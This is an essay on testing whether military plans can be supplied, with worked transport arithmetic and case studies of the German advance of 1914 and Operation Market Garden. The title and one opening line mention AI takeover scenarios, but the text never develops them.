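# Can the plan be supplied? Logistics tests of military campaigns and of AI takeover scenarios

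## How does one test whether a plan can be supplied?

Logistics feasibility analysis compares what a plan needs, by place and date, with what the available transport, stocks and production can deliver. Military staffs do this before a campaign, and historians do it afterwards to find out whether a failed campaign could have succeeded. The subject is usually an army that needs food and ammunition at a growing distance from its base, but the method works for any undertaking that uses up physical goods. That includes scenarios in which AI systems seize power or build up industry at great speed, which require chips, electricity, machinery and labour.

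A bold plan runs a high risk of defeat, while an infeasible plan breaks down even if the enemy does nothing, though the two can look alike on a map. General Winfield Scott's march on Mexico City in 1847 was bold. According to History of War's *Defence Logistics in Military History*, Scott landed 8,600 men near Vera Cruz and took the port, but lacked the wagons and horses to bring all his stores forward. He left some behind, bought animals and food along the way, and halted at Puebla for almost three months to build up supplies, many of them from the surrounding country. Then he cut his own link with the coast and marched on the capital, which he occupied in September. Taking supplies from the territory an army passes through, instead of bringing them along, is called living off the country. Scott risked isolating a small army in hostile territory, but after Puebla he had good reason to think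 he could feed it.

Seven years later, in 1854, the British government gave an order that looked no more daring than Scott's march but was much less practicable. It told Lord Raglan to take the Russian naval base at Sevastopol as quickly as possible. Raglan protested that his 26,000 men, weakened by cholera and typhus, were not fit to do it. He had also asked for 2,000 tons of fodder, which did not come until 1855, so he left most of his animals behind and took only enough to pull about 300 wagonloads. His men went short of food and his cavalry horses began to die. The allies did capture Sevastopol in September 1855, but by then the British had bought mules all over the Middle East, cleared the harbour at Balaclava and built a light railway to the front.

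### What an army uses, and how it arrives

The requirement is the quantity of supplies a force or project uses per day. The historian Ian M. Brown, writing in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, describes the British army in France as having, by early 1916, a standard daily load of twenty railway wagons for each infantry division. Five wagons carried the men's food (two of bread, two of groceries and one of meat). Ten supplied the division's transport, nine with oats and forage for the horses and one with petrol. Coal, mail, ordnance stores, vehicle spares and miscellaneous goods took one wagon each. Supplying the transport therefore took twice as many wagons as feeding the soldiers. Ammunition and building materials travelled separately, in quantities that rose and fell with the fighting.

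Every day, staff at the base ports filled fifteen of each division's twenty railway wagons and sent them forward automatically. Workers at a regulating station, a sorting point further up the line, added the other five and made up trains of forty wagons, enough for two divisions. Each train ran to a railhead, the last point supplies can reach by train. The divisions fetched their goods from there, and soldiers often carried them on their backs for the last stretch to the trenches. Every stage had a throughput, the quantity a route, port, railway or factory can move or produce per day.

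Supply requirements vary widely between theatres. In February 1917 Frederick Maude, who commanded the British force in Mesopotamia, estimated that four infantry divisions and one cavalry division needed 500 tons of rations, forage and fuel a day, plus 100 tons of mail, canteen goods and stores and between 10 and 120 tons of ammunition. This was roughly 120 to 145 tons per division. The American army in France forecast that the 4 million men it expected to have would need 92,000 tonnes of supplies of all kinds a day, or 23 kilograms each. Hot climates increase the need for water. A man doing hard labour in the heat of the day may need up to two litres an hour, and the labourers who build the supply line need it as much as the troops it serves.

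The requirement is also the figure that planners have most often got wrong. No one in authority in 1914 foresaw how fast the armies would use up munitions, and all the major powers ran short in 1915. British shell expenditure in France rose sharply from the second quarter of 1917, although the force grew only from about 1.6 million men to just over 2 million. 1914-1918-online attributes the rise mainly to the reorganisation of British supply lines after their near-breakdown on the Somme in 1916, which allowed more shells to reach the guns. An army's estimate of its needs depends partly on the supply it has learned to expect, so a careful count allows for a range.

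Roads must also carry divisions on the move, as well as their daily supplies. Researchers at RAND, the American research institute, found that moving a division takes significantly more transport than resupplying it for a day. A staff can stockpile supplies over weeks but can't do the same with movement. If fresh divisions come up the same road that supplies the divisions in front, the plan may fail on the days of the move even if the road has enough capacity on average.

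American planning doctrine treats whether a plan can be supplied separately from whether it is a good idea. The *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, a digest of the US armed forces' doctrine for joint planning, defines planning as working out how to use military capabilities "in time and space" to reach objectives at an acceptable level of risk. An earlier edition, *Joint Pub 5-0*, lists adequacy, feasibility and acceptability as distinct concepts. In staff usage, an adequate plan would accomplish the mission if it worked, a feasible plan can be carried out in the time allowed with the available forces and resources, and an acceptable plan is worth the expected losses and expense. A planned encirclement can be adequate and acceptable but infeasible because there are too few trucks to supply it.

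To test transport, the US Army training text *Theater Movement Program* has planners list the daily shipping requirement for each pair of origin and destination and compare it with shipping capability. A theatre-wide total would hide local shortages, such as when a column has run out of fuel 300 kilometres inland while the port has a surplus.

### Van Creveld's *Supplying War*

Historians came late to this kind of counting. Martin van Creveld's *Supplying War*, published in 1977 and reissued with a postscript in 2004, made it a method. In the postscript, van Creveld recalled that little had been written on the subject when he began, and that almost the only people drawn to it had been a few Austro-Hungarian officers between about 1866 and 1914.

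In the *Introduction*, van Creveld defines logistics as the practical art of moving armies and keeping them supplied, a definition he assembled from the nineteenth-century theorist Jomini's writings. He argued that before commanders can think of manoeuvre, they have to be sure of some 3,000 calories a day for each soldier and of roads that are open at the right time. He called these matters of requirement, supply and transport "the hardest facts of all". He complained that in other historians' books, armies seem able to go in any direction, at almost any speed and distance, once the commander has made up his mind. He added that neglect of such limits has probably ruined many more campaigns than enemy action, but this is a guess about frequency that seven case studies cannot establish.

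The case studies run from the seventeenth century to the Second World War, and include the German advance of 1914 and the Allied campaign of 1944. For each, van Creveld asked what the army consumed, where those supplies came from and how much the roads and railways could carry. The approach was new enough that *The American Historical Review* credited the book with reinterpretations on practically every page, as quoted in the second edition (2004).

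Van Creveld's largest claim is that before 1914 armies mostly fed themselves from the districts they marched through, and got into trouble chiefly when they stopped. Most historians had thought that armies depended on magazines, the fortified stores of flour and fodder behind the front. Ammunition added little to an army's supply needs. Sean Manning notes in Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"* (2021) that the Prussian army of 1870–71 fired 56 rounds per infantryman and 199 per gun, less than it had carried with it at the start. By 1914 armies needed a steady flow of shells and spare parts, which the countryside could not provide, so they could no longer move far from their railways.

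The main critic of van Creveld's *Supplying War* is the historian John Lynn, who devoted a chapter to it in *Feeding Mars* (Lynn 1993), a volume he edited. H. G. W. Davie sets out the dispute in an essay for the book's fortieth anniversary. Lynn objected that "living off the country" lumps together practices as different as billeting, requisition, forced contributions, purchase through contractors and plunder. He also argued that village ovens could not bake enough bread for a large army, so the army had to draw on magazines. Davie replies that armies brought field ovens, set them up a march or two behind the troops, and could supply them with flour from nearby provinces. He concludes that van Creveld overstated local requisitioning and that Lynn understated the effort of hauling flour over long distances.

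A supply requirement stated in tonnes alone can mislead badly, because the transport needed depends on weight multiplied by distance. Lynn estimated that fodder made up 90% of an early modern army's supplies. Davie corrects this to 78% by weight for the months after the harvest, when 40,000 horses ate 800,000 pounds a day and the soldiers and camp followers ate 225,000. But the army cut its fodder about five miles away, while flour from a magazine might travel fifty. Multiplying weight by distance gives about 11 million pound-miles a day for the people's food and 4 million for the horses', so fodder accounted for only about a quarter of the transport work.

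The book also omits the American Civil War and all naval and amphibious supply, gaps that van Creveld acknowledged in the second edition. Book and Sword adds that the model has been little tested outside Western Europe, where armies needed ovens for leavened bread; an army that ate rice might have faced other limits. The same review criticizes the book for scattering numbers through the text "as ornaments" and describing its model in words, whereas Donald Engels had built an arithmetical model in his work on Alexander the Great. This last criticism seems to me the most damaging for anyone who wants to reuse the method.

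### The arithmetic of delivery

The core of the count is short. For a fleet of trucks working from a railhead:

daily delivery = trucks × share in working order × payload × working hours per day ÷ (2 × distance ÷ speed + loading and unloading time)

The terms before the division sign give the tonnes the fleet could move if each trip took one hour. The bracket is the turnaround time, the hours a truck needs to load, drive out, unload and drive back. Distance appears only in the bracket, and it is doubled because the empty drive back takes as long as the loaded drive out.

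In an invented example, an army has 1,000 trucks, 80% of which work on a given day. Each working truck carries 4 tonnes, runs 20 hours a day with relief drivers, averages 25 km/h in convoy and spends 5 hours per trip loading and unloading. Each division needs 600 tonnes a day.

| Distance from railhead | Turnaround | Delivery per day | Divisions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 13 hours | about 4,900 tonnes | 8.2 |
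| 200 km | 21 hours | about 3,000 tonnes | 5.1 |
| 300 km | 29 hours | about 2,200 tonnes | 3.7 |
| 400 km | 37 hours | about 1,700 tonnes | 2.9 |

After the army has advanced 300 kilometres, the fleet that supplied eight divisions can supply barely three, even though the enemy has destroyed nothing and every truck runs as well as before. To keep all eight in action at 400 kilometres, the army would need about 2,775 trucks to deliver 4,800 tonnes a day.

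The formula can also be solved for operational reach, the greatest distance at which transport can still supply a force well enough to fight. With the same fleet, eight divisions can operate about 104 kilometres from the railhead, five divisions about 204 kilometres and three about 382. Reach therefore depends on the size of both the force and the fleet, so a planned advance can't be tested without knowing how many divisions will take part.

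Which remedy helps most also depends on distance. If better-organised depots cut loading and unloading from 5 hours to 2, deliveries would rise by 30% at 100 kilometres but only 9% at 400. Better roads that raised speeds from 25 km/h to 35 would increase deliveries by 21% at 100 kilometres and 33% at 400. *Motor Transport Operations*, a chapter of a US Army manual, makes the same distinction between local hauls, where loading takes up much of the time and a truck makes two or more trips per shift, and line hauls, where driving takes up most of the time and one trip may last a full shift or longer. When vehicles are short, the manual recommends shortening the turnaround by driving faster or working longer hours, but warns that haste causes accidents.

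The share of trucks in working order deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. The American army in France used 274,000 vehicles of 219 makes and models, and the variety of spare parts made repair so difficult that at times, as in the Meuse-Argonne offensive of 1918, half the available trucks were out of service. If the share in the example is 50% instead of 80%, the delivery at 400 kilometres drops to about 1,080 tonnes, which is less than two divisions need. Long hauls over bad roads wear trucks out, so the share tends to fall as the distance grows.

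The same calculation works for railways, with days in place of hours. If a division needs twenty wagons a day and each wagon takes nine days to return, that division alone needs 180 wagons in circulation, plus a reserve to cover those under repair.

### Carriers, bottlenecks and delay

The formula gives gross delivery, but carriers consume part of what they carry. Trucks consume a modest share. If each truck in the example burns 30 litres per 100 kilometres, a round trip to a point 400 kilometres away takes 240 litres, or about 180 kilograms of petrol, which is roughly 4.5% of the load. Tyres, spare parts and the drivers' food add to the loss.

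Horses eat whether or not they are moving. A wagon with a one-tonne load and four horses might cover 25 kilometres a day, with each horse eating 10 kilograms of dry fodder, the daily ration that Davie cites from the historian G. Perjes. A delivery 100 kilometres away then takes eight days there and back, and the team eats 320 kilograms of the load. If the destination is a little over 300 kilometres away, the horses eat the whole load on the round trip. Beyond that distance, adding wagons delivers nothing unless the horses can graze or the army finds fodder on the way. Armies with horses therefore depended heavily on local grass and on the season.

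Trucks or wagons are one link in a supply chain, which can deliver no more than its lowest-capacity link can handle. If a port can unload 6,000 tonnes a day, the railway can carry 3,500 and the trucks can deliver 4,900, the troops get 3,500. The railway is the binding constraint, meaning the input that limits the total however plentiful the others are. Another thousand trucks would deliver nothing more to the front and would burn fuel that has to come up the same railway. *Theater Movement Program*, written by army instructors, therefore counts what terminals can receive and clear as part of capability, as well as what vehicles can carry.

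The weakest point in a supply line is often a mundane one, such as a port without wharves or a shortage of trucks. At Basra, the port for the British campaign in Mesopotamia, ocean-going ships had no wharves for the first year and unloaded in midstream into barges. Workers then had to bring the cargo ashore, sort it and store it before sending it up the Tigris. Book and Sword reports van Creveld's view that the Axis armies in North Africa in 1941 and 1942 suffered less from the sinking of their convoys than from the lack of ports and railways. Everything for an invasion of Egypt had to go east from Tripoli or Benghazi by truck along a single coast road, and there were too few trucks and spare tyres. If that is right, safer convoys would mostly have left more supplies waiting in Tripoli.

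A planner who has found the binding constraint can usually relax it, given time. Lead time is the delay between ordering capacity, such as a factory or power plant, and having it working. It can decide a campaign, just as quantity can. When the Central Powers drove the Russians back nearly 450 kilometres in 1915, German railway builders were still 125 kilometres short of the new front in mid-August. The Ottomans began their war in Mesopotamia with a 360-mile gap between the railhead at Ras-el-Ain and Samara, north of Baghdad. They closed it in October 1918, when the war was nearly over.

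Stocks can cover a shortfall for a while. In the invented example, eight divisions at 400 kilometres use 4,800 tonnes a day and receive about 1,730, which leaves them 3,070 short. A forward dump of 30,000 tonnes would cover that gap for just under ten days, which may be enough if the plan needs only a week of fighting at that distance. A dump at the port would not help, because moving the supplies forward would take the same trucks that are already short.

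### Impossible, later, or smaller

A claim that a plan "cannot be supplied" may mean that no effort would make it work, that it would work later, or that it would work with a smaller force. People arguing about a failed campaign often switch between these meanings, even though what the commander should have done instead depends on which one is correct.

Plans are rarely strictly impossible to supply. One that relies on a horse-drawn column beyond 300 kilometres is impossible if there is no fodder on the route, because neither adding wagons nor waiting helps. But that verdict depends entirely on the lack of fodder, and someone on the spot may find a way around it. During the war with Mexico, Brigadier General John Wool took his force and its supply train across rugged, desolate country that Thomas Jesup, the army's quartermaster general, had thought impossible to cross. Wool had carefully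 worked out his requirements and set up a main depot on the Texas coast and a forward base at San Antonio. According to History of War, he reached Monclova and went on to Parras without losing a soldier, and with enough material left to help another American force.

More often the transport on hand will support part of the plan. In the example, three divisions can fight at 400 kilometres (on slightly short supplies) but eight cannot, so the commander has to decide whether three are enough to win. In 1856 the British government cut the transport corps it had built up in the Crimea to 1,200 men. Sir William Codrington, the commander there, protested that so small a corps could support only one division. Britain could still send an army overseas, but only a very small one could move far from its port. Throughout the First World War, long overland routes by pack animal also limited the forces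 that Ottoman commanders could bring into action in Mesopotamia and the Caucasus.

Some plans become feasible only once missing supply capacity is built, so a test must also ask whether the purpose can wait. In Mesopotamia, the relief of Kut could not wait. An Ottoman army besieged a British force there, on the Tigris, from late November 1915. Relief columns attacked from 4 January to 24 April 1916 and failed, largely, in Brown's judgement, because their supply line could not support enough troops. The garrison surrendered on 29 April. Meanwhile the War Office had taken over the campaign and begun to build docks and depots at Basra and to send out river craft, railway material, animals and trucks. Maude took command in August and wrote that "the whole crux of the question is one of supply and transport". He waited until 13 December to advance, then took Kut on 25 February 1917 and Baghdad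 two weeks later.

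## Did the German advance of 1914 outrun its supplies?

Maude could wait four months before advancing, but the German army that invaded Belgium in August 1914 had to move quickly, because its chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, wanted to beat France within six weeks and then turn on Russia. His right wing, the northern end of the German line, marched through Belgium towards Paris. In early September the French and British counter-attacked near the river Marne, and the Germans fell back to the river Aisne and dug in. Arguments about whether the offensive could have worked usually begin with a document that Moltke's predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, wrote as he was retiring in the winter of 1905–06.

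### The memorandum and its missing divisions

In his memorandum, *The Schlieffen Plan (1905)*, Schlieffen argued that a frontal attack on the French fortress line between Belfort and Verdun had little chance of success. Most of the German army would instead march through the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg and attack the French from the north-west. If the French then took up a position behind the Aisne and the Oise, with their left flank resting on Paris, the Germans would have to go round the city to the west and south.

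The march round Paris needed more troops than Germany had. For the advance against the Aisne, the Oise and Paris, Schlieffen wanted 33½ corps, each normally of two divisions. Of these, seven were to march round Paris and six were to surround it on the western and southern sides, but those six did not exist. Schlieffen asked for at least eight new corps and added that railway capacity would determine how many of them could reach the right wing. He also warned that, whatever preparations Germany made, it would find itself "too weak to continue operations in this direction".

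Terence Zuber, a historian and former US Army officer, has centred his case on these missing troops. In *The Schlieffen Plan Debate 1999-2011*, he writes that the memorandum required 96 divisions, while Germany had 72 in 1906 and only 68 on the western front in 1914. He calls the missing 24 "ghost divisions". Terence Holmes, his most persistent opponent, disputes that description and titled one of his articles "All Present and Correct", but his totals for the army required and the army sent are much the same as Zuber's. Holmes counts 48½ corps in the memorandum and 34 in Moltke's western army, or 70%. On the front between Paris and Verdun, Schlieffen wanted 33½ corps and Moltke had 22.

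### Was the memorandum a plan?

Zuber argued in 1999 that Schlieffen's memorandum had never been Germany's war plan. It assumed a war against France alone and left East Prussia undefended, although German intelligence in 1906 thought Russia could still send about 25 infantry divisions against Germany. In Schlieffen's last and largest war game, in November and December 1905, the Germans defended on both fronts and counter-attacked close to their own railways. Zuber concludes that Schlieffen wrote the memorandum to argue for a bigger army. On his account, retired generals claimed after the war that it was a plan that would have brought victory, so that they could blame Moltke for spoiling it.

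Most specialists have rejected most of this. *The Schlieffen Plan* (Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross 2014) collects the replies from a 2004 conference in Potsdam. Robert Foley argued that Russia's weakness after 1905 changed what Germany had to plan for, and that Zuber had underrated the staff rides, the exercises in which Schlieffen and his officers worked through possible campaigns. Annika Mombauer stressed how openly offensive German deployment planning was before 1914.

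Zuber says that in the western staff ride of 1905 the German army fought in Belgium and Lorraine, nowhere near Paris. Gerhard Gross contradicts this with new documents, copies of the maps from Schlieffen's last staff ride, on which officers had gamed the envelopment of Paris from both west and east. But Gross agrees with Zuber that the memorandum was not a worked-out operational plan for a war against France, let alone for a war on two fronts. Gross regards it as guidance for Schlieffen's successor.

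Holmes takes a third position. He reads the memorandum as a serious plan for a war in which Russia stayed out, and he blames Moltke for attempting something like it in a two-front war with far too few men.

Events in 1914 suggest that at least the idea of the envelopment was still current. Moltke's deployment order had the whole right wing swing through Belgium around a pivot at Metz and Thionville. Alexander von Kluck, who commanded First Army at the outer end of that wing, recalled in *Alexander von Kluck on the First Battle of the Marne, September 1914* that directions of 28 August sent him west of the Oise towards the lower Seine, which would have taken him past the far side of Paris. On 10 September the Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, wrote in his diary that "Schlieffen's notes have come to an end".

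Zuber therefore seems to be right about the status of the document but wrong about the thinking behind it. Its status matters for a supply test, because a memorandum that called for eight new corps, and said the army was too weak without them, cannot be judged to have failed as a plan. Moltke's campaign can be tested because he ordered it and his armies carried it out.

### First Army's march

Moltke changed the German plan to respect Dutch neutrality, partly to keep the Netherlands open for German trade, and so gave up the railways around Maastricht. The 600,000 men of First and Second Armies had to pass through a gap 19 kilometres wide near the Belgian fortress of Liège, and they depended on capturing the railways there quickly and intact. In *The Schlieffen War Plan*, a Marine Corps student thesis, Petersen (2008) blames this bottleneck for much of the later trouble.

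*The tempo of operations in the summer of 1914*, an essay on the campaign's marching rates, gives the distances that First Army covered after Liège fell. The table lists them with a running total.

| Dates | Route | Distance | Per day | Total from Liège |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–23 August | Liège to Brussels and Mons | 155 km | 22 km | 155 km |
| 23–30 August | Mons to Cambrai, Albert and Cantigny | 165 km | 24 km | 320 km |
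| 30 August–5 September | on to the Marne (left wing) | 110 km | 18 km | 430 km |

The standard day's march in German field regulations was about 22 kilometres, so no single week of this marching was extraordinary. The strain came from keeping it up for three weeks while also fighting battles.

First Army was on time, but it took a shorter route than Schlieffen had intended. His route would have taken it past Brussels by 23 August and to Abbeville, near the Channel coast, by 1 September. Instead it reached Mons on 23 August, some 120 kilometres east of the line he had sketched. The longer route would have been much harder to finish in time. Zuber points out that the well-known map of the plan, which the General Staff drew only in 1911, shows the army reaching the Somme on the 31st day of mobilisation. He guesses that the march round Paris would have taken at least another 20 days.

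### Roads, trains, horses and trucks

The evidence for First Army's supply is thin. Bombing in April 1945 destroyed most of the Prussian army's archive, and van Creveld found no reliable figures for the troops' daily consumption or for how many trains crossed Belgium and what they carried. The nearest thing to a participant's account is *Movements and supply of the German First Army during August and September* (Kuhl and Bergmann, 1929), a 233-page treatise by two retired German generals, published by the US Army's staff school at Fort Leavenworth. Hermann von Kuhl had been First Army's chief of staff, according to 1914-1918-online, so he knew its columns and depots at first hand. But he was also a defender of Schlieffen's plan, and declared around Christmas 1920 that it would inevitably have brought victory if Germany had kept to it. His admissions of shortage are therefore stronger evidence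 than his assurances that supplies were adequate.

The roads were the first difficulty, because armies had grown and each unit took more baggage. In *The wheel that broke*, the chapter of *Supplying War* on 1914, van Creveld notes that France had just under 500,000 trained men in 1870 and more than four million in 1914. A German infantry battalion had four wagons and carts in the 1870 war and fifteen in 1914, when a typical corps had 16,250 horses and 2,550 vehicles.

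The historian John Keegan calculated that a corps on the march filled 29 kilometres of road and could cover at most 32 kilometres in a day, so its head reached the next halt when its tail had barely left the last one. Schlieffen's memorandum put eight corps on five roads to cross the Meuse below Liège. That averages 46 kilometres of men and wagons per road, not counting the seven reserve corps behind them. Van Creveld criticises Moltke for crowding more than one corps onto each road, but Schlieffen's memorandum had already planned to do so. In 1914 the supply units behind the corps fell into disorder at the start and never recovered.

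The railways performed better than their reputation suggests. Each German army needed at least six trains a day, and got them even where three armies had to share one line. Petersen writes that the retreating armies wrecked lines faster than German engineers could repair them. Van Creveld agrees that the demolitions were worse than the Germans had expected, but finds that the damage was much lighter behind First and Second Armies than further east.

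The railhead still fell behind the armies. The historian David Stahel, writing in 2009, put the armies on the right wing about 100 kilometres from the nearest railhead by the time of the Marne. First Army had by then marched some 430 kilometres from Liège, so the usable railway behind it must have advanced roughly 330 kilometres in three weeks. This suggests that the railhead moved at about three-quarters of the army's speed, though the estimate is rough because roads and railways took different routes. The repair work was impressively fast, but horses and trucks still had to cover a long gap.

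First Army had 84,000 horses, which by Petersen's figures needed nearly two million pounds of fodder a day, or about 900 tonnes. Stahel reckons that a wagon took a week to travel from the railhead to the troops and back. If four horses pulled each wagon and it carried a tonne, delivering 900 tonnes a day would have required about 6,300 wagons and 25,000 extra horses, which would have eaten another 250 tonnes a day. The army could not have fed its horses from the railway at that distance, so it had to find fodder locally, and the staff had made few preparations for this. *No Arrangements to Feed any Horses* describes how the problem passed down to junior commanders. Cavalry divisions were supposed to draw on a nearby corps once they had used up the day's supplies, but they often moved from one army to another, so no corps could plan for them.

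The German troops ate better than their horses. Belgium and northern France were fertile and the harvest was ready, and van Creveld thinks Schlieffen correctly assumed that the troops could live off the country. The horses often ate green corn, which made them ill. Petersen describes one cavalry unit that had to halt two weeks into the offensive because it lacked supplies and ammunition, and a cavalry division that left the line because its horses were exhausted and starving.

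The army relied on trucks for its shells. A light motor column had 15 trucks carrying three tonnes each and averaged about 30 kilometres an hour. A truck could drive 100 kilometres to the front and back within a day, so it delivered about as much as 21 of the wagons described above. Moltke had created the army's motor transport companies, and van Creveld holds that they alone kept the advance going. But trucks were the hardest part of the supply system to replace, and Germany had only 9,639 registered in 1914. Drivers worked round the clock, spare parts ran short, and Petersen reports that nearly 60% of the army's motor vehicles had broken down by 9 September.

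### What decided the Marne

The Germans dug in on the Aisne after a counter-offensive had forced them back. Military History Online's *The Schlieffen Plan and a Two-Front War* instead gives the popular version, that they ran out of supplies and dug in along the Marne.

Van Creveld did not think that supply failures caused the German defeat on the Marne, though readers often credit him with that view. He found that the army suffered shortages and "hungry days" and worked its horses to death, but that enough ammunition came forward and no unit lost an engagement through lack of supplies. Had the Germans won, he argued, distant railheads, lack of fodder and exhaustion would have prevented much of a pursuit. All but one of their armies had already gone too far beyond their railheads, and engineers could have repaired the railways quickly only in First Army's area. He thought Schlieffen had behaved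 "like an ostrich" over supply, but he considered the improvisation that got the army as far as the Marne a considerable achievement.

Stahel gives supply more weight. He argues that the offensive had passed its peak before the battle began, because underfed horses took so long over each trip that the right wing became disastrously short of ammunition. He adds that German officers never properly examined this failure, and that the army repeated it in Russia in 1941. His account and van Creveld's can both be partly true, since an army can be short of shells without losing a fight for lack of them. But to show that supply decided the Marne, one would need an engagement that the Germans lost or broke off because their guns had no shells, not just evidence that the railhead was far away.

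Petersen goes further than either and calls inadequate logistics the reason for the plan's strategic failure, because it slowed the Germans. The marching figures fit this explanation poorly. First Army averaged 24 kilometres a day in the last week of August, and *The tempo of operations in the summer of 1914* attributes the later drop to 18 kilometres to the scale of the fighting. Supply shortages may have hurt the Germans less directly, since starving cavalry cannot scout far and German commanders approached the Marne with only a vague idea of where the French were.

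That ignorance is central to the official German account, published in English as *Germany's Western Front*. It describes orders that took hours or days to arrive and army commanders who changed direction without knowing what their neighbours intended. Many of the people who wrote and reviewed it came from the General Staff and had reasons to prefer an explanation that did not blame the war plan. But Kluck's memoir supports them on one important decision. He says that he wheeled inwards across the Oise on 31 August, away from the route past Paris, because Second Army's success had given him a tactical opportunity. During the night of 2–3 September, Moltke's headquarters ordered the armies to drive the French south-east from Paris, with Kluck's First Army guarding the flank. Kluck's turn left his army east of Paris, a large fortress from which the French could attack it.

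Holmes thinks the Germans had too few troops whatever route they took. The French had retreated to a line running from Paris to Verdun, and Moltke had neither the strength to break through it nor the extra corps to go round it. Joseph Joffre, the French commander, was also moving troops towards Paris on intact railways, faster than the Germans could follow on foot. But HistoryNet calls the Marne a close-run battle, in which small changes in events and decisions might have produced a different outcome.

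The shortage of troops was also a transport problem. If Holmes is right that Moltke needed many more corps on the right wing, they would have had to march on roads that were already full and find fodder in districts the leading corps had stripped. Keegan concluded that there was no room for the 200,000 additional men Schlieffen's design required. Moltke could get a smaller army to the Marne and keep it fighting there, but it was probably too small to finish the war in the west. Russia was mobilising, so he could not wait for better railways.

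## Could the Allies supply Operation Market Garden and a drive into Germany?

Thirty years after the Marne, British, Canadian and American armies crossed much of the same country in the opposite direction, using trucks instead of the Germans' horses. They had landed in Normandy on 6 June 1944, broken out at the end of July and chased the beaten German army across France and Belgium. By 10 September the Americans were within 40 miles of the Rhine and the British within 60, but both were running short of supplies. That day Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander, approved a plan to cross the Rhine before the Germans recovered, proposed by Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery, who commanded the British and Canadian forces in the north, known as 21st Army Group.

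The US Army historian Charles MacDonald, in *The Decision To Launch Operation MARKET-GARDEN*, describes a two-part plan. In Market, airborne troops would seize the bridges along a corridor of about 80 miles to Arnhem on the Lower Rhine. In Garden, the British Second Army would drive up the corridor and on to the IJsselmeer, the inland sea in the middle of the Netherlands. This would outflank the West Wall, the German frontier defences, and leave the British well placed to invade the north German plain.

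The drive into Germany was a separate undertaking from Market Garden, with its own supply needs. People who argue about September 1944 often treat the two as one, as did some of Eisenhower's generals. At a conference on 22 September, Eisenhower asked them to distinguish between the supplies needed to reach the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district, and those needed to reach Berlin.

### Too few aircraft for one lift

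The Allies had three airborne divisions and a Polish brigade ready for Market, but too few aircraft to carry them all at once. *Operation Market Garden and Modern Airborne Insertion* (Martinez, 2018) lists 1,274 transports and 2,264 gliders available from the American troop carriers, and the Royal Air Force had another 485 aircraft and 885 gliders. Powered aircraft were the limiting factor because every glider needed one to tow it. The plan for the first day used 88% of the powered aircraft but only 15% of the gliders.

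The first lift brought in 19,820 men, about two-thirds of the 30,481 who eventually landed. With the same number of men per aircraft, landing all of them at once would have taken nearly 2,400 aircraft, some 600 more than the Allies had. Two flights on the first day would have made up most of the shortfall, but the American troop carrier commander, Paul Williams, allowed only one because the September days were short and he had too few ground crews. The planners therefore spread the landings over three days.

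They also had only a week to prepare. Lewis Brereton, commander of the First Allied Airborne Army, received the order on the afternoon of 10 September, and the aircraft took off on the morning of the 17th. The staff had spent four months planning the Normandy airborne landings, which involved 17,262 men.

Spreading out the landings made the plan depend on several days of good flying weather in a row. One field order described the region's weather as "very unreliable", though the planners expected it to be at its best in summer and early autumn. Fog delayed the second day's flights by several hours, and bad weather kept most of the Polish brigade in England until 21 September. Brereton's headquarters later admitted that the weather had been poor but no worse than it should have expected. Losses and damage also reduced the number of aircraft available. On the first day the troop carriers lost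 35 aircraft, and another 291 came back damaged, nearly a fifth of those that had flown.

The same aircraft also had to bring supplies. On the second day American heavy bombers dropped some of the cargo because the troop carriers had no spare capacity. Supplies reached Arnhem from across the North Sea, but the Germans held most of the planned drop zones there, so they captured much of the food and ammunition within a mile or two of the troops it was meant for.

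Martinez considers the airborne half of the operation a success, and quotes the commanders of both American divisions praising the accuracy of the drops. That is a fair judgment of the flying, but the British at Arnhem needed as many men as possible near their bridge on the first day, which accurate drops on later days could not provide.

### One road and borrowed trucks

The British XXX Corps, which led the ground attack, had about 20,000 vehicles and, for most of the way, one main road. In places the road ran along an embankment above fields too soft for tanks. At 35 vehicles to the mile and ten miles an hour, the corps would need 57 hours to pass any one point, about as long as its commanders hoped to take to reach Arnhem. Ammunition, fuel and bridging equipment had to use the same road, and German counter-attacks cut it several times. Before the invasion, Allied planners had rejected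 Flanders as a main route because of its many waterways, and MacDonald notes that the Dutch lowlands were virtually the same type of country.

The British also had to borrow trucks. The Americans immobilised three newly arrived divisions in Normandy and used their vehicles to carry 500 tons a day to Montgomery's forces. American planners allowed 650 tons a day for each division in action, so this was less than the planned supply for a single division.

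The British had already made a similar sacrifice. For about two weeks, Second Army left VIII Corps west of the Seine so that the corps's vehicles could supply the rest of the army. VIII Corps arrived late on the eastern side of the corridor, where the road was badly exposed.

### Why the attack failed at Arnhem

The British 1st Airborne Division landed six to eight miles west of the Arnhem bridge. Airmen had objected to landing any closer because they expected heavy anti-aircraft fire and thought the ground near the bridge too soft for gliders. There were too few aircraft to bring in the whole division on the first day, so part of it had to guard the distant landing grounds for the second day's flights and could not join the advance on the bridge. Only about 700 men, a force built around one battalion, reached the northern end of the bridge, which they held until 21 September.

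The German forces were also stronger than most Allied officers expected. Eisenhower's headquarters, known as SHAEF, thought the Germans had the equivalent of eleven infantry and four armoured divisions to defend the whole West Wall, and declared that this force could not hold it. Four days before the attack, the airborne corps estimated that the Germans had no more than 50 to 100 tanks in and around the Netherlands. A later warning that two SS armoured divisions might be refitting near Arnhem turned out to be true.

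MacDonald writes that this warning arrived too late to affect Eisenhower's decision. But the Allies still had time to cancel the operation, as they had cancelled most of their earlier airborne plans. *Lessons Learned from Operation Market Garden* (Fox, 1994) recounts that Miles Dempsey, who commanded Second Army, told Montgomery in person that he was worried about German tanks. Dempsey had suggested landing at Wesel, further up the Rhine and closer to the Americans. Montgomery refused on the advice of air commanders, because the anti-aircraft defences there were among the densest in Europe.

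Meanwhile, XXX Corps fell behind schedule. The Germans blew up a canal bridge at Son, north of Eindhoven, and British engineers had to build a replacement overnight. The Allies did not take the road bridge over the Waal at Nijmegen until the evening of 20 September, when the men at Arnhem bridge were close to collapse.

Shortages of fuel and shells seem to have contributed little to these delays. Fox includes supply shortages among the lessons of the operation, but most of her evidence concerns the Allied armies in general, not the column on the road to Arnhem. Supply contributed to the defeat indirectly, by limiting the first lift and delaying VIII Corps. German armour and the distance from the landing grounds to the bridge probably mattered more. With another 600 aircraft, the British could have landed their whole division on the first day, but they would still have had to march to the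 bridge against stronger opposition than they expected.

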